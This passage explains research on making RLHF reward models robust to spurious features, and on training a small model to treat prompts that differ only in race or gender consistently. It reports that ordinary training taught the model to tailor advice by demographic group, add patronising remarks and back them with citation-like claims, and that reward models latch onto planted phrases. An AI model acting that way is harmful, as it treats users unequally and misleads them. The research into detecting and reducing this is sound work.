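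A developer can also label two responses as equally good when training the reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines such ties with pairs that differ in quality. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The researchers make the ties by attaching two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is useful.

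If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) is the resulting probability of preferring the first answer, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, a model based on Gemma 2 9B scored 87.8% with this method, compared with 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with an earlier method that also added artificial pairs.

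Srivastava and colleagues chose unrelated questions because a rewrite meant to change only the style of an answer may also change its content. Their results only partly support this choice. Ties made from unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, but a version that used rewritten answers did best on a test of rewording and irrelevant additions. Another drawback for the company is that unrelated questions make every difference irrelevant, so they can't be used to teach a reward model to ignore the country of a degree but not a missing course.

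Two other methods split the reward model's internal description of a text into two parts and calculate the reward from only one of them. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) trained the part that determines the reward to be statistically independent of a named feature. They too planted "Yes, you are right." in the training data, and varied how often it accompanied the better answer. In the worst case, their reward model was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for the penalty that Wang and colleagues use and 47% for ordinary training. Like the earlier penalties, requiring independence can discard legitimate information that correlates with the feature.

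Ng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a learner can find the legitimate criteria without anyone naming the unwanted feature, by identifying what all the people giving feedback have in common. These people must share the legitimate criteria and must not all share a bias. If every recruiter penalized foreign degrees, for example, the learner would keep that penalty.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, don't name the unwanted feature either. They divide the model's representation into two parts, calculate the reward from one, and train the other to contain nothing that predicts people's preferences. When they planted a stock opening phrase mostly in preferred responses, their model's accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 11.4 for a standard reward model. It isn't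 obvious why their model relied so little on the phrase, since it predicted preferences in the training data. Limits on how much information the first part can hold may have helped. The method sorts information by whether it predicts preferences, so it doesn't account for a principal's decision to disregard a predictive feature.

### Prompts that differ in one word

Demir and colleagues left the reward model alone and changed how training uses its scores. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts from public collections of user requests, health questions and facts about well-known people. In 1,636 pairs, one prompt says "black" where the other says "white", and in the remaining 946 the difference is between female and male. A language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol then checked and labelled them according to a policy that the researchers had developed with experts:

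- *Invariant* pairs (1,737) should get the same substance, depth and tone. Cooking instructions are an example.
- *Dependent* pairs (379) need different answers, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers, or when sex changes a health risk.
- *Agnostic* pairs (466) can reasonably get either similar or different answers. Advice before a blind date is one example.

A "dependent" label required naming the specific content that should differ, and positively worded requests were labeled invariant by default. The dataset also has 725 prompts with no human subject.

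The researchers started from Qwen3 4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. They trained it to follow instructions, using 10,000 conversations that never referred to a person. The resulting model treated the two versions of a prompt much alike but was not very helpful. They then trained it on invariant pairs for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, using rewards from Skywork.

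Ordinary GRPO raised the model's rewards on the prompts with no human subject, the study's measure of general helpfulness. It also widened the gap between demographic groups in yes-or-no decisions and made free-text answers less even-handed. When a user asked how to help "white grandma" choose a Medicare plan, the trained model offered general guidance, but for "black grandma" it recommended culturally competent support and suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". The model also backed some of its remarks about race and gender with what looked like citations.

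### Four ways to connect the two prompts

Demir and colleagues linked the prompts in four ways. Let x be a prompt about a woman and x′ the same prompt about a man, with y a response to x and y′ a response to x′. The reward model gives y the score r(x, y).

*Response matching* takes a partly written answer and compares the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token under the two prompts. Training penalises any difference. Unlike most consistency training, this method doesn't have the model copy its behaviour on a clean prompt, so the model's behaviour can shift under both prompts. It also penalises harmless differences, such as "she" versus "he".

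*Reward symmetrisation* scores each response under both prompts and uses the average:

½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))].

Here τ is a fixed set of rules for swapping demographic words, so "She can call her doctor tomorrow" becomes "He can call his doctor tomorrow". Averaging lowers the reward of a response that scores well only under its own prompt, but it doesn't penalise the gap between the two scores. A response that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats one that scores 5 under both prompts.

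*Reward expectation matching* compares the average reward μ for responses to x with the average μ′ for responses to x′, and adds the penalty

½ (μ − μ′)².

The penalty adjusts the reward of each response. Suppose the woman's responses average 5, the man's average 3, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. A response to the woman's prompt that scores one point above the others in its group loses 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 from its training reward. A response to the man's prompt that scores one point above the others in its group gains 0.2. The ordinary reward still applies, so the model keeps learning which answers are good.

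This can go wrong because scores under different prompts don't share a common scale. Suppose the two sets of answers are equally good, but the reward model adds 2 points to everything under the woman's prompt. After swapping the gendered words where necessary, the average scores would be:

| Prompt used for scoring | Answers written for the woman | Answers written for the man |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's | 5 | 5 |
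| The man's | 3 | 3 |

Reward expectation matching compares the reward for the woman's answers under her prompt, which is 5, with the reward for the man's answers under his, which is 3. The method is meant to close this 2-point gap, even though nothing is wrong with the answers.

*Transformed reward expectation matching* compares both sets of answers under the same prompt, first the woman's and then the man's. With E for the average, its penalty is

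½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

In the table, both comparisons give a gap of zero. If the man's answers really were one point worse, they would score 4 under the woman's prompt and 2 under the man's. Comparing across prompts would then give a gap of 3 points, while comparing within each prompt would give the true gap of 1.

Scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt also reveals tailoring that equal averages can hide. Suppose each set scores 5 under the prompt it was written for and 4 under the other. Reward expectation matching compares two averages of 5, so it changes nothing. The transformed version compares 5 with 4 under each prompt, and that one-point gap is the kind of bonus Skywork gave.

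### Forced choices and free text

The researchers used three tests with fixed answers. DiscrimEval asks for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The difference-awareness benchmark, described earlier, includes questions on which the model should treat two groups equally. The model trained with ordinary GRPO had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval and the lowest accuracy on those equal-treatment questions. The third test, BBQ, did not distinguish between the methods. Even the model trained with ordinary GRPO looked less biased on BBQ than before reinforcement learning, while its free-text answers were getting worse.

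For free text, three AI judges scored each answer on four criteria: whether the advice would stay the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same ability, whether the tone was the same, and whether the answer avoided irrelevant remarks about race or gender. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four, and transformed reward expectation matching had the highest overall score. All the methods reached similar rewards on the prompts with no human subject, so by that measure the improvement did not reduce helpfulness much.

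Response matching did well on the tests with fixed answers but much worse in free text. A forced choice can depend on a single token, which is what response matching compares. A long answer can diverge at any of hundreds of tokens. If the two versions had a 1% chance of producing different tokens at each step, only about 5% of 300-token answers would remain identical. Most such differences would be harmless, but one can introduce a phrase about race or gender, and the model then writes the rest of the answer to fit it.

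One pair of prompts asked about the role of a "change management executive", male in one prompt and female in the other. The difference between next-token probabilities was only 0.007, but the difference between the finished answers was 0.26. The answer about the man listed ordinary duties and added that gender didn't matter, while the answer about the woman described her as a champion of inclusion and credited women with more empathy. The judges gave the pair 27 out of 100.

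The other methods failed in different ways. Reward symmetrisation reduced stereotypes but produced whole paragraphs of unrequested remarks about gender, perhaps because Skywork scored such remarks highly under both prompts. Reward expectation matching still produced responses that differed in substance and mentioned diversity for only one group. Most of the remaining faults under the transformed version were disclaimers and unnecessary comments.

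Demir and colleagues acknowledge that every method slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning but none prevented it. After reward expectation matching, for instance, the gap on DiscrimEval was far larger than at the start. Doubling the weight of the transformed penalty reduced that gap but also lowered the general reward, accuracy on equal-treatment questions and free-text scores.

### When the difference should count

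A model could score well on invariant pairs by ignoring race and gender altogether. The researchers therefore ran further training on a mix of invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts with no human subject. They applied reward symmetrisation or the transformed penalty only to the invariant pairs and used ordinary rewards for the rest.

On dependent pairs, the AI judges' scores fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed near their starting level under both alternatives. The models used relevant demographic information about equally well in all three cases, but those trained with ordinary GRPO lost points for poor judgement and tone. On agnostic pairs, both alternatives scored higher than ordinary GRPO, whether the judges' instructions favoured similar answers or tailored ones.

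The tests with fixed answers were less encouraging. On questions where the right answer depends on the group, ordinary GRPO and reward symmetrisation improved accuracy, while the transformed version's accuracy stayed below both. The transformed version was better at preserving equal treatment, so some of its success may have come from detecting group differences less often. The gap on DiscrimEval also grew to the same size under all three methods. Adding dependent examples protected the free-text answers to those examples but removed the transformed version's advantage in yes-or-no decisions.

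Demir and colleagues suggest that the model learns the boundary between the two kinds of request. The free-text scores support this, but the fixed-answer tests suggest that the model learned it only partly.

### How far the results reach

All these results come from one small model that doesn't reason before it answers, and a larger one might tailor its answers more subtly. The training covered only two attributes with two values each. The word-swapping rules don't change names, so the training does little to stop the model from tailoring its answers to a background it infers from a user's name.

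People could dispute the labels. Some families would welcome being told about a service for Black patients, if one exists, and might object to a method that trains the model not to mention it. The researchers plan to release the pairs but not their scoring instructions, because they don't want to present their judgements as the correct answers.

The free-text scores depend on LLM judges, which can themselves react to labels. The three judges gave identical scores on 81% of ratings for invariant pairs, but most of those ratings were near the top of the scale, and agreement beyond chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise but not any bias the judges share.

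Each judge also saw only one answer at a time and had to imagine how the model would have treated the other group. A judge can catch a patronising remark this way, but could easily miss that one answer omits a useful option if both answers look sensible. Showing a judge both answers, with the demographic words removed where possible, would test for such omissions more directly.

Matching average rewards has a weakness too, since it ignores differences in spread that MMD would detect. A model could give poor advice to half of one group without penalty if very good answers to the other half kept that group's average reward unchanged.

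### What credentials and authorship would require

Swapping one university for another often makes advice inaccurate, which swapping "she" for "he" usually doesn't do. Suppose the company's model writes feedback to an applicant from Lyon and calls her average of 14 out of 20 strong. If the rules replace only "Lyon" with "Leeds", the sentence describes a mark that Leeds would not normally give. The reward model may lower the score because the text is odd, and training would count the drop as evidence of unequal treatment.

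Changing an essay's author causes the same trouble. A teacher's assistant might tell a student to add more of her own memories to an essay. If the rules change the author to an AI, that advice makes little sense, even if the assistant judged the writing fairly.

The company would therefore need a more careful rewriting step that converts marks, course names and licences along with the university. It could use official conversion tables for the facts and a language model for the wording. People would then have to check a sample, because of the danger Srivastava and colleagues describe. Changing the text to the other version and back should restore the original, but that doesn't prove the version in between was true.

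The company could instead compare only the parts of the answer that need no rewriting, such as the assessment of a work sample, or replace both degrees with "recognised bachelor's degree" before scoring. This replacement would remove false gaps caused by the universities' names, but the reward model could no longer detect wrong information about either university.

The labels would have to depend on the purpose. A Leeds degree and a recognised Lyon degree would form an invariant pair for the data analyst's job, but a dependent pair for a job that requires a local licence. Labels for pairs that differ only in an essay's stated author would also depend on the purpose. The training data would need enough dependent pairs to show whether the model still reports a missing course or licence, and the company should test this with both fixed and open questions.

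Before any of this, the company could test its own reward model as Skywork was tested, by scoring identical feedback under the Leeds and Lyon applications. If the scores differ by the same amount for every piece of feedback, GRPO will cancel the difference. If the reward model gives its highest scores to different feedback for the two applicants, ordinary training is likely to teach the model to write different feedback for each.

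If a screener only gives a score, the company should compare the scores directly. When the right score is 7, a reward model might penalise 6 and 8 equally, so two applicants' scores could differ by two points even though the rewards are equal.
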